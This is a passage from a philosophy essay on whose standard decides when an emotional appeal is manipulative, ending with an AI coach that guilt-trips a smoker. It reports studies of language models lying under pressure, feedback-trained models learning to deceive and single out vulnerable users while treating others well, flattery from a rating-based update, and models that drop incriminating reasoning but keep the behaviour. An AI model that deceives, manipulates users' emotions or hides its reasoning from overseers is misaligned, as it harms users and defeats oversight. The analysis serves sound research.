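| Karen, 2021 | she thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but didn't | 26% |
| Karen, later reply | she lied *although* her statement was true, or didn't lie *because* it was true | 82% |

The low figures all come from answer options that separate what the speaker attempted or thought from what he or she did, and the promise experiment gives good reason to distrust that format. When people are asked directly whether the speaker lied, most say yes. Noggle's premise about lying therefore still holds, though not as a rule that everyone accepts.

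Truth also makes some difference in experiments without the suspect format. Turri and Turri found that people who had to decide as fast as they could called 59% of the true statements lies, compared with 90% of the false ones. After at least thirty seconds' thought, the figures were 58% and 94%. When 103 people had to describe a statement in one word of their own, 20% used "lie" or a related word if it was true and 58% if it was false. Turri and Turri now favour the interpretation that lies are typically false, just as birds typically fly. A true lie would then be like a penguin, which is a bird but not a typical one. If "manipulative" works the same way, Leon acts manipulatively but isn't a good example of a manipulator.

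No experiment appears to have tested this for "manipulative". *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) mentions a series of studies by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis as the only ones that explicitly address how ordinary people conceive of manipulation, and calls for more. An experimenter could tell four groups about Leon, varying whether he believes the factory is harmless and whether it is. The experimenter should ask each group both whether Leon acted manipulatively and whether he manipulated his neighbours, since the answers may differ. Until then, the experiments on lying are only indirect evidence, because a lie contains a statement that we can compare with the facts, whereas Leon uses only a photograph and some gossip.

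### Whether Leon's neighbours were manipulated

We could reconcile the two verdicts by saying that Leon acted manipulatively but manipulated nobody. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) supports this by treating manipulation as a "success concept", so an attempt alone isn't enough. Leon would then be like a man who puts what he thinks is poison in someone's tea when it is really her medicine.

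But it is odd to call Leon's attempt a failure. He wanted a frightened town and a council seat, and he got both. If he reads about the leak in the newspaper, he won't conclude that his plan went wrong.

Whether he succeeded in manipulating anyone therefore depends on what we count as success. In *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, success means that a hidden influence steered the target towards an outcome. By that test the neighbours were manipulated, provided they didn't see what Leon was up to. They also fall short of the manipulator's ideals, as Barnhill requires in her draft, since Leon thinks they should be calm and they are terrified. (Her further condition about self-interest is harder to apply, because groundless fear is usually bad for people and this fear may save their lives.)

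We can conclude that nobody was manipulated only if successful manipulation means leaving the target with an emotion that doesn't actually fit. Anyone who reconciles the verdicts this way uses the influencer's standard to decide whether someone acted manipulatively, and actual fit to decide whether someone was manipulated. This is consistent and even seems sensible, since we ask about Leon's conduct to judge Leon, and about the neighbours' fear to know whether they should get rid of it.

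Noggle's recent work allows a different answer. In *Manipulation* (2025), he argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes, and he discusses the theory's main elements again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). Werner says of an earlier version that it seems neutral on whose perspective determines what counts as a mistake. If Leon's perspective determines this, he led his neighbours into a mistake, because he thinks it is a mistake to fear the factory. If the facts determine it, we have to look for something the neighbours really got wrong.

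### A fitting fear on false grounds

The neighbours are right that the factory is dangerous, but their reasons are mistaken, because the foam came from rotting leaves and the boy caught something at school. They are right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

Noggle's requirement that the beliefs behind an emotion be true already covers this, because the neighbours' beliefs about the foam and the boy are false. So Leon misled them even if we ignore what he believed. He meets the standard of actual fit if we only compare their fear with the danger, but not if we also check whether the beliefs behind the fear are true.

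The basis of the neighbours' fear matters to them. The photograph may lead them to keep their children out of the river but go on giving them tap water. If a biologist explains the foam, their fear may disappear while the leak continues. Othello would be no better off if Desdemona really had been unfaithful with a man he had never heard of, because Iago's handkerchief would still have made him jealous of Cassio and put Cassio in danger.

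Checking the grounds makes the standard stricter, possibly too strict. Leon might have shown people a genuine test result and misremembered the date. Hardly any real appeal is accurate in every detail, so a false belief should count against an appeal only if the emotion depends on it. One way to check is to ask whether the neighbours would still be afraid, and of the same thing, if someone corrected the error and told them nothing else. Correcting the date would make no difference, but without the foam and the boy they would have no reason to be afraid.

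The two standards still disagree if we give Leon better evidence. Suppose he finds genuine laboratory results that show solvent in the tap water. He is convinced they are forgeries, and he hands out copies because he expects them to cause a panic. The neighbours' fear now fits, and they have a good reason for it, one that would survive their learning everything about the factory. They are wrong only about Leon. By the influencer's standard he is as manipulative as ever, because he believes he is using forged documents to frighten people. He fails the care standard too, since he would have handed out actual forgeries just as readily. It seems right to say that he acted manipulatively but that nobody was manipulated. The neighbours could resent what he tried to do to them and still be glad to have the results.

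Such cases must be unusual. A person who believes there is no danger rarely has good evidence of one to show people, so he has to use something like the foam instead. Most cynics who turn out to be right will therefore have misled their targets about something, and someone who judges by the facts can object to that without knowing what the cynic believed.

Exposing Leon's manipulation could also mislead people about the water. In another of Turri and Turri's experiments, 123 people read that Samantha tells her boss that a colleague is in the board room. Some read that she was "replying" and others that she was "lying". On a seven-point scale, agreement that the colleague was there averaged 5.39 for "replying" and 2.29 for "lying". If the word "manipulative" has a similar effect, which nobody seems to have tested, people who hear that Leon manipulated the town may conclude that the water is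 safe. A journalist who has found out about both the foam and the solvent should report them together.

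## Choosing a standard to suit the purpose of the judgment

Before choosing between the influencer's standard and actual fit, it helps to ask what the judgment is for. Leon's private opinion of the factory matters a great deal to voters deciding whether he should keep his council seat. It hardly matters to parents who want to know whether the water is safe.

Several people may have to judge the same appeal for different reasons. Suppose Nadia runs a hospital's bowel-screening programme and writes to people who have missed an appointment. At the top of the letter she puts a photograph of a widower with two small children, above the words "Don't leave it too late". Most readers come to believe that one in ten people who skip the scan will die of the disease, but in this example the true figure is one in a hundred. Nadia's manager has to decide whether to reprimand her, and Nadia has to decide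 what to put in next month's letter. Tom, who received the letter, was too frightened to wait three weeks for a scan, so he paid £900 for a private one and now wants his money back. The health ministry has to decide whether other hospitals may send similar letters.

### Blaming someone and guiding oneself

The manager mainly needs to know what was in Nadia's mind. If she expected readers to overestimate the risk tenfold and chose the photograph for that reason, she deserves a reprimand, even if nobody opened the letter. If she tested a draft on a panel of patients who happened to judge the risk correctly, she deserves none. But she may never have considered how readers would react to the photograph. She would then pass the influencer's standard, because she didn't think the fear excessive, so the manager also needs the care standard to detect her carelessness.

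The drawback is that the manager has to find out what Nadia believed. Werner thinks this difficulty affects a whole community, because people who can't detect manipulation can't easily keep up shared practices of blaming, justifying and excusing one another for it. If the manager can't establish what Nadia thought, he can still prove that the letter misled people and tell her so, without accusing her of manipulation.

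When Nadia plans the next letter, she does better to aim for actual fit because, as with Smith, that gives her a reason to check. She could have twenty patients read a draft and ask them how big they think the risk is. Testing takes time, though, and some people who would have come in for a scan may not come in the meantime.

### Protecting and compensating the target

When the letter arrives, Tom needs to know how afraid to be. He can learn little about that from Nadia's sincerity, so actual fit is the right standard for him. Because he doesn't know the risk, he needs a doctor to tell him. Nadia's motives matter to him later, when he decides how far to trust the hospital's next letter.

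His claim for £900 is harder, since somebody has to pay. If we judge by actual fit, the hospital pays even if Nadia tested the letter carefully. One defence is that the hospital chose to frighten people and can bear the loss more easily than Tom. But a hospital that pays for every excessive fright may stop sending warnings, and some patients need them. If we judge by what Nadia believed, Tom gets nothing unless he can prove bad faith.

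Courts have faced a similar choice over false statements. In English and American law, someone suing for fraud generally has to show that the speaker made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. In the English case of *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They expected to get the official consent they needed, but the Board of Trade refused it. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for fraud and lost, because they had believed what they wrote. A year later Parliament passed an Act requiring directors to compensate investors for untrue statements in a prospectus, unless the directors had reasonable grounds for believing the statements.

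Fraud law therefore combines the two standards. An investor can't win a fraud claim over an honest mistake, or over a true statement that the director believed was false, which is roughly Leon's position. The 1890 Act moved the test for prospectuses towards the evidence standard, which seems a reasonable compromise for Tom too. He would get his money back if the hospital had no good reason to think the letter gave a fair impression of the risk.

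United States consumer law goes further in the target's favour. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, treats a claim or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. If an advertiser aims at a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It can stop a misleading advertisement without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone. But to get a court to impose civil penalties for breaking one of its rules, it has to show that the company knew it was breaking the rule or that the circumstances imply it knew.

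The comparison with emotional appeals is only partial, because these rules concern beliefs. Suppose a reader knows that the risk is one in a hundred and is still terrified by the photograph. The fear may not fit the risk, but the reader has no false belief to support a claim of fraud or deception.

### Setting a policy, and Noggle's division of labour

The ministry can't sensibly base its rule on what each letter-writer privately thinks, because it would then allow a photograph from a sincere writer and forbid the same photograph from a cynical one.

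Noggle reached a similar view in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018). His first paper on manipulation had started from the wrongs that ordinary decent people do to friends and loved ones, but by 2018 he was writing about health care and public policy. Werner reports that he proposed different standards for different purposes. When we ask as a matter of interpersonal ethics whether someone was guilty of acting manipulatively, we should go by the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the target. When we ask whether to encourage, discourage or prohibit nudges by healthcare professionals, objective criteria might serve us better.

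A surgeon is responsible for an influence he chooses deliberately, even if some influence was inevitable. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that no policy is needed, because every choice has to be presented somehow. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, and if he gives both he has to put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. To decide which wording surgeons should use, the ministry also needs to know how afraid patients should be and which wording brings them closest to that level of fear.

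Using actual fit for policy has drawbacks. Suppose Nadia's letter leaves eighty readers in a hundred with about the right amount of fear and twenty in terror, while a plain letter terrifies nobody but leaves fifty too calm. The ministry can use the standard to identify which readers have unfitting emotions, but not to decide how to weigh one group against the other. Letting governments decide which emotions fit is also dangerous. A ministry can do this fairly safely for fear of a disease, because it can check its view against mortality figures. It would be much less safe for a government to ban speeches that arouse more anger at it than it thinks it deserves.

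### Whether this leaves one concept or two

Werner objects that Noggle's division of labour could leave the ethical and policy uses of "manipulation" with no systematic connection, because the ethical use would depend on each influencer's ideals and the policy use on objective ones. If a minister announced that hospitals had manipulated patients and a moral philosopher replied that nobody had, they would be talking about different things.

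How serious this is depends partly on a choice Noggle describes in his survey of political manipulation. Theorists can treat "manipulation" as a technical term and stipulate what it covers, or they can follow ordinary usage. A ministry can define the word in a regulation, but once the minister uses it on television, people will hear an accusation against Nadia.

The distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated may supply the missing connection, if we judge the first by the influencer's beliefs and the second by actual fit, as we could with Leon. An influencer then acts manipulatively when he tries to leave someone with an emotion that doesn't fit, and what he was trying to do depends on his beliefs. Similarly, a burglar who opens an empty safe was still trying to steal. Both uses of the word then rely on the same idea of fit. The manager wants to know whether Nadia was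 trying to produce an unfitting fear, and the ministry wants to know how often letters like hers produce one.

This works well for both Iago and Leon. It also gives observers some help in working out what the influencer believed. If the fear is ten times too great and Nadia had the mortality figures on her desk, the size of the mismatch is evidence that she knew the fear was excessive. Where reasonable people disagree about how much fear fits, the mismatch is small, so the evidence is weak.

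The connection is less satisfactory when a careful influencer makes an honest mistake. If Nadia's panel gave her a false impression, her readers would count as manipulated although nobody was trying to manipulate them. Many people would prefer to say that she misled them. Perhaps being manipulated requires something more than an unfitting emotion, but then we need to say what. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, for instance, behaviour counts as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, whether or not its cause had any intentions. That may be a good account of being manipulated, but it doesn't describe what an influencer like Iago is attempting, so it can't provide the connection.

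The connection also fails for Mark's threat to his wife Carola, because the fear he meant to arouse was fitting. People who call his threat manipulative must have something else in mind. So the distinction works as a reply to Werner for appeals that work by arousing the wrong emotion, but not for everything people call manipulation.

### Where the Mistake Account stands

Noggle's later theory, the Mistake Account, does not clearly settle whose standard counts. He introduced it in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) to explain why we use one word for both tricking people and pressuring them, and defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake". Werner finds this definition apparently neutral on whose view counts, but adds that Noggle may still judge by the influencer's view, since he presents the theory as an extension of his earlier one,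 not a revision.

The account of pressure complicates this, because it requires targets to act against their own better judgment. Suppose Nadia's assistant telephones a patient every evening until he books a scan he has decided he doesn't need. The booking is a mistake by his own judgment, even if the scan is a good idea. So for pressure, the theory seems to rely on the target's view, which Noggle rejected in 1996 as a measure of fitting emotion. That doesn't tell us whose view to use when someone arouses fear or guilt by trickery.

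According to its publisher's description, Noggle's 2025 book defines manipulation as a kind of influence that operates by introducing a mistake. This wording fits the standard of actual fit better than the earlier wording did, because a person can attempt to cause a mistake and fail, but an influence can hardly operate by introducing a mistake unless there is one. It doesn't rule out the influencer's standard, because "mistake" could still mean what the influencer considers one.

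Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is bad also supports judging by actual fit. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. If the badness has to come from the mistake, the mistake should be real, and Leon's opinion can't make it real. Noggle could again appeal to what Leon was trying to do, but then the badness of actual mistakes would explain only part of what is wrong. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher who has debated the theory with Noggle, questions whether mistakes have the right sort of badness at all.

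Noggle's encyclopedia entry, last revised on 31 March 2026, still lists the influencer's view and the objective view as rival positions and doesn't place the Mistake Account on either side. His article *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* appeared the same day among the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). The journal planned a debate in which Noggle and Cohen would each set out a view and answer the other's, with comments by four more philosophers to follow in March 2027. For now, anyone who uses the Mistake Account to judge an emotional appeal has to choose which standard defines a mistake.

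### Doing without a single definition

Cohen would say that the search for one correct standard is misguided. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. It is a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples to a greater or lesser degree. What unites them is the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism, and certain features make the metaphor more or less apt. Applied to Iago and to Nadia's letter, the features give something like this:

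| Feature | Iago | Nadia's letter |
|---|---|---|
| He or she intends to work on the target as one works a mechanism | clearly | perhaps, if she only wants bookings |
| The influence gets into the target's head | clearly | to some extent |
| It exploits a psychological vulnerability | Othello's jealousy | parents' fear of leaving their children |
| It isn't transparent | he hides his whole purpose | the purpose is obvious, the reason for the photograph less so |
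| It has unwanted effects on the target | disastrous ones | Tom's fright and his £900 |
| It differs from what people expect in the situation | a friend shouldn't do this | hospitals usually send plain reminders |

Some of these features concern the influencer and others the target, so Cohen doesn't have to choose whose standard counts. The letter is somewhat manipulative, and Iago's scheme is extremely manipulative. The list doesn't explicitly include actual fit or the influencer's belief about fit, although both would often affect how a case scores.

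This describes ordinary speech quite well, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide. The manager can't reprimand Nadia for being somewhere in the middle of a continuum without saying what she did wrong. Cohen also can't conclude that an act is wrong just because it is manipulative, since he thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad. For example, he thinks it is manipulative to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly, but he sees nothing wrong with it.

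Gibert (2023) argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* that when manipulating someone is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. If Leon has wronged his neighbours, then, we should be able to name the right he infringed, perhaps a right not to be deceived. It would no longer matter much whether we called him manipulative.

Her view is harder to apply to guilt. If everything Mike told Janice was true, it is hard to say which right he infringed in getting her to cancel her holiday. One could propose a right not to have one's guilt inflamed, but according to the encyclopedia, a right invented to fit the case would make the theory ad hoc, so there must be independent reasons to believe in it. The question of whose standard counts also arises for each right. People can infringe some rights innocently, as when someone walks across a field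 he sincerely believes is his own. Whether Mike can infringe Janice's right innocently depends on what the right protects, and we would have to settle that before using it to judge him.

Barnhill (2022), as the encyclopedia reports, suggests that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein (2025) doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against some forms of it and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

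Barnhill's approach is useful for Nadia's letter. Tom complains that the photograph made him think the risk was ten times greater than it is. Another reader might complain that it made her cry, although she understood the risk. The hospital can address Tom's complaint by printing "1 in 100" beside the photograph, but the other reader would want a different photograph or none. The hospital can respond to both complaints without deciding whether the letter was manipulative.

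Some decisions require a verdict on whether an appeal was manipulative. Medical ethicists often hold that consent to treatment is valid only if nobody manipulated the patient into giving it. If a surgeon frightens a patient into an operation, someone may have to decide whether her consent counts, and a list of troubling features won't settle that. Since consent is supposed to protect the patient, it seems right to ask whether her fear fitted the risk and whether she had good grounds for it. If the surgeon was sincerely mistaken, he may not have acted in bad faith, but the patient still agreed to the operation because of a danger that didn't exist.

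## Whose judgment counts when the persuader is an AI

The influencer's standard requires someone with a view about how much guilt, fear or hope the target ought to feel. A judge can ask Nadia or the surgeon what they were thinking, but when a chatbot makes the appeal, it isn't clear whom to ask.

Omar is trying to quit smoking with an app whose "coach" is a chatbot. A small health company runs the app, and a much larger developer trained the language model that writes the coach's messages. On his first day Omar asks the coach for tough love and tells it to talk him out of every cigarette. After three weeks he smokes one cigarette at a wedding and confesses to the coach. It replies that his daughter will remember the night he chose a cigarette over her. Omar lies awake feeling like a terrible father, and in the morning he pays for another year of the app.

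If one cigarette after three weeks merits guilt of about 2 out of 10 and Omar's is at 8, his friends can see that it doesn't fit without asking what anyone at the company thinks. But Noggle's and Hanna's definitions both concern what an influencer meant to do, and nobody at either company wrote the sentence about Omar's daughter or even knew that he had one.

### Four candidates

The model produced the sentence, so it is natural to start there. Anyone can open a fresh conversation with it and ask how guilty a man should feel about one cigarette after three weeks. Suppose it answers that lapses are common and he shouldn't punish himself. If we count that answer as the model's belief, the coach worked Omar up to a level of guilt that it believed excessive, and it acted manipulatively by the influencer's standard. (Strictly, we would also need its estimate of how guilty Omar already felt and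 how guilty the message would make him, but we can ask for those too.)

Asking the model how much guilt is fitting gives no verdict if its answers keep changing. If it recommends self-forgiveness when the question mentions a "slip" and remorse when it mentions a broken promise to a child, there is no particular amount of guilt that it thinks fitting. A model with a steady answer can be worse. If it recommends guilt of 8 for every lapse, the coach isn't manipulative by the influencer's standard, just as the husband wasn't when he never doubted that his wife was betraying him by going out. A company could arrange this by training its chatbot to hold that customers deserve whatever guilt sells subscriptions, and then the chatbot's appeals to guilt would never count as manipulative by that standard.

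The people who trained the model finished their work months before Omar went to the wedding, so they had no belief about his guilt. They may have believed in general that guilt should be proportionate and tried to train the model accordingly. Judged by that belief, they did not act manipulatively, because they were trying to prevent guilt like Omar's. That seems fair to them, but it leaves nobody answerable for the message. Noggle describes a similar puzzle about a campaign advertisement whose makers disagree about whether the fear is justified, but his researcher, director and candidate can all look at the advertisement. The developer's beliefs give a clear verdict only if the developer set out to make the model inflame people.

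The company that runs the app is more like Omar. Its manager, Petra, instructed the coach to be persuasive and to remind members what they stand to lose. She rightly thinks smokers should be afraid of lung cancer, but she has never considered how guilty anyone should feel about a cigarette at a wedding. So we can use her beliefs to judge the fear she asked for, but not the guilt that the coach aroused instead.

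Petra may know even less than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and selects whichever increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on a platform. If Petra lets software try a hundred messages on lapsed members and keep those that bring the most renewals, she may never read the ones it keeps. Like Barnhill's narcissist Maria, she would then have no view about whether the emotion fits, although she may be a kind person.

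The remaining case is Omar, who asked for tough love. If his own beliefs decide what fits, then feeling terrible fits when he believes he deserves it, and at three in the morning he does believe that. But this again uses the target's ideals as the standard, and it fails as it did with Janice. By that standard, if a depressed woman asked a chatbot to tell her how badly she had let everyone down, the chatbot would be helping her by doing so.

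Omar asked to hear hard things about smoking in a harsh tone, so the coach may be blunter with him. But his request didn't cover a distorted picture of him as a father, and he couldn't have agreed to that particular sentence because it didn't exist yet.

The influencer's standard applies as usual when a user asks the chatbot to help persuade someone else. Omar's sister might ask it for a message that will make their brother ashamed of missing their mother's birthday, then read the message and send it. She is the influencer, so we can ask her how ashamed she thinks he should be.

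### Whether a model has a judgment to consult

Whether it makes sense to ask the model is partly an empirical question. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether language models lie, which required distinguishing a model's statements from its beliefs. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first gave a model a prompt in which honesty conflicted with another aim. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt they used, including asking a model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood and encouraging it to stand by a false statement it has already made.

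The researchers then asked the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. They treated a consistent answer as the model's belief and recorded no belief when the answers conflicted. They counted a model as lying if what it wrote under pressure contradicted its belief. Among the ten models in their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63%. These percentages are approximate, because the automatic grading matched the researchers' own on 86.4% of a sample of 150. Newer models have since replaced all ten, and the newer models' rates may be quite different.

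With this design, researchers can tell Paul's honest mistake from Leon's cynicism. They compare the model's belief with the truth to see whether it is mistaken, and its statement with its belief to see whether it is lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more often right (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). On this benchmark, the larger models were less likely to mislead people by honest mistake but no less likely to do so knowingly.

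Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean a stable answer that a model gives when nothing is pushing it to lie. They don't claim to have settled whether models believe things the way people do. Belief in this sense may be enough for the influencer's standard, since we often work out what people believe from what they say when they have nothing to gain.

A model might also have a stable belief that makes little difference to what it says. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this with an index based on Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth:

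Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 90% and two others 10%. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the opposite, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a systematic liar's claims depend on their beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If it claims that one likely and one unlikely statement are true and the other two false, r is 0 and the index is 1.

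Iago would therefore score close to 0 and the careless salesman close to 1, so the index separates two characters whom Klenk's definition puts in the same category.

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had small language models act as shopping assistants. A customer wants a certain feature, and the model is privately told that the cheapest product has it, that the product lacks it, or nothing about whether it does. The researchers built 3,600 scenarios and tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

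| What the model knew | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers to estimate what it held true. They concluded that the training had made it less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about what the truth was. This is a problem for the influencer's standard because what such a model holds true after the training, though we can still find it out, no longer explains much of what it tells the customer.

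None of this evidence is about whether emotions fit. Ren and colleagues left out any proposition whose truth is subjective or widely debated, which would exclude most questions about how guilty someone should feel. They also counted only explicit falsehoods, although emotional appeals often work by omission. The coach, for example, didn't mention the three weeks, but it told Omar nothing that he could look up and refute.

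Liang and colleagues come closer to emotions in a second set of 2,400 scenarios, which cover 100 different AI assistants. Another model labelled the replies for faults including empty rhetoric, such as claiming that a red car combines style, charm and adventure, and paltering, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out the high risks. A customer who hears only about the returns may well become more hopeful than the fund merits. But the labels describe only the wording, and don't record how hopeful anyone became or how hopeful the model would have said a customer should be. People who also labelled replies agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They would probably find it just as hard to agree on how much hope fits.

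A researcher could adapt the MASK design to emotions. She would describe fifty lapses like Omar's and ask a model several times, in neutral terms, how guilty each person should feel from 0 to 10. Next she would tell the model to keep these people subscribed and have it write to them. In a separate conversation she would ask it how guilty each message would make the reader feel, and she would ask real readers the same question. If the model recommends a guilt level of 2 but writes messages that it predicts will produce an 8, it is doing what Noggle's manipulator does, as nearly as a machine can. If its recommendations range from 1 to 9 depending on how she words the question, she would have to record that the model had no belief to compare its messages against.

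### Reading the judgment from the model's reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and a reader might look there for what the model thought, much as Shakespeare's audience learns Iago's plans from his soliloquies. If the coach wrote in its reasoning that Omar had done nothing very wrong but that guilt about his daughter would get him to renew, that would be strong evidence of manipulation under the standard based on the influencer's own judgment.

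We can't count on finding anything so explicit because, as Ren and colleagues point out, some models' reasoning may be censored or unavailable. Reasoning at length also doesn't make a model more candid. Liang and colleagues found that models produced more empty rhetoric and more paltering when prompted to reason step by step.

Reasoning that never mentions guilt also proves little. Joan could write pages about generosity before choosing the bracelet. If a developer penalised a model during training for writing incriminating remarks, the model might stop writing them but keep sending the messages.

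### Emotional pressure that nobody designed

An AI coach can come to scold people without anyone planning it. Suppose Petra's company trains its coach further on members' ratings. The coach answers confessions in various ways, and the training makes the kinds of answers that get a thumbs-up more likely. If members who are hard on themselves reward a scolding, the coach will scold more.

Williams and Carroll (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that something like this can happen. They trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to do so through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to notice. If 2% of people are vulnerable and Petra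 tries out the coach on twenty colleagues, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is vulnerable. She could then sincerely believe that her coach treats everyone well.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI said the update had unintentionally made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and reinforce their negative emotions. One of the changes behind the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to make users angrier than they should have been, so by the influencer's standard none of its staff acted manipulatively, which is probably the right verdict on them. But a user who grew angrier at his brother over a weekend of such conversations would still have had anger that didn't fit the situation.

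### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Some philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention. In a chapter written with Fleur Jongepier, Klenk repeats Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating you but adds that she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, Baron explains, because manipulating is something one means to do. On this view, if machines can't mean to do anything, they don't manipulate and can only be instruments that make a human manipulator more effective. So if no human is using Omar's coach to work on his guilt, he has received a harmful message, but nobody has manipulated him.

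Omar may reply that it makes no difference to him. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's state of mind would be the same. This supports the idea that a machine can leave someone manipulated, but it is weaker evidence that a machine can act manipulatively, because the cyborg schemes as Iago does, and it's hard to picture scheming without intentions.

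The opposite reply is that manipulation requires no intention, only a certain effect on the target. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson test this in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They imagine Jane, who has had a superstitious fear of stepping on cracks since childhood. A thin streak of mud on the pavement looks like a crack and frightens her. The mud caused a fear that doesn't fit, but it would be silly to say that the mud manipulated her.

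To exclude the mud, Pepp and colleagues propose that a thing's behaviour or features count as manipulation only if they are there partly because they tend to influence people in that way. Cracks frighten people, but that isn't why the mud looks like one. Facebook's advertising algorithm does meet the condition, since it shows someone an advertisement because the advertisement is likely to make her click. Joan's presents meet it too, because the guilt they cause is part of why she gives them.

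The message meets the condition if the coach scolds Omar because members who felt guilty gave the coach high ratings or renewed, but not if the sentence was a fluke, however badly he slept. To find out which it was, we would look at what the training rewarded and how often the coach writes such things, without needing to know what the coach thought.

The condition is only one part of a definition, since an honest poster about lung cancer also meets it. That poster is on the wall because it frightens people. The definition must also say that the emotion falls short of an ideal, and whose ideal that is. If we no longer ask what the coach intended, it would be strange to measure Omar's guilt against the coach's opinion of it. An account without intentions therefore goes most naturally with the standard of actual fit or the evidence standard.

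The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same chapter for a more modest reply, that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Pepp and colleagues do suggest that, just as we say a washing machine has decided to play pranks on us, it may be useful to talk as though YouTube's recommendation algorithm manipulated its viewers. Such talk could help us predict what the algorithm will do, criticise its developers or consider how to regulate it. But this is one of three approaches they describe, and they find it most promising to adopt a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. One of their reasons is that people who regulate manipulation would otherwise have to make unreliable judgments about other people's minds.

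In a later chapter of the volume, Sven Nyholm accepts that a machine can relate to people in a manipulation-like way, much as a robot can have a facial expression like a person's without having feelings. He also accepts that machines can belong to teams that manipulate, in which people design, monitor and update the machine and decide whether to keep using it. The second description is more helpful to Omar, because it includes people he can complain to.

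Klenk's account, on which manipulators disregard whether they are showing people reasons, seems to suit the coach well. If members reward scolding, the coach will scold whether or not the scolding shows anybody a reason to feel guilty. But "disregard" is a criticism only of something that could have paid attention. Pepp and colleagues remark in a note that a rock also shows no concern for anyone, but that we can call its concern *insufficient* only if we could require more of it. The encyclopedia mentions a related possibility that avoids this problem by tracing the coach's manipulativeness to a designer who didn't intend it but took too little care to prevent it.

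A second case, alongside Omar's, makes the replies easier to compare. Suppose a software fault sends another member, Dina, a message meant for someone else, asking her to call a clinic urgently about her scan. She is terrified for an hour, though nothing is wrong with her.

| Reply | The coach that learned to scold Omar | The fault that frightened Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation requires an intention | not manipulative | not manipulative |
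| Only the effect on the target matters | manipulative | manipulative |
| The behaviour must occur because of its tendency to have that effect (Pepp and colleagues) | manipulative | not manipulative |
| Machines influence people in manipulation-like ways or as part of a team (Nyholm) | manipulation-like, and possibly manipulation by the team | probably neither |
| Manipulators disregard whether they reveal reasons (Klenk) | manipulative, if a program can disregard something | not manipulative, since the fault has no aim |
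| The designer took too little care | depends on what she tested | depends on how easily she could have found the fault |

Dina's case shows that a designer's carelessness isn't enough to make a message manipulative, because a careless designer can also produce an ordinary accident. Pepp and colleagues' condition distinguishes the accident from the scolding, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the scolding. It seems best to call the coach's message manipulative if the guilt doesn't fit and the coach writes such things because they work on people, and to blame whoever could have found this out and didn't.

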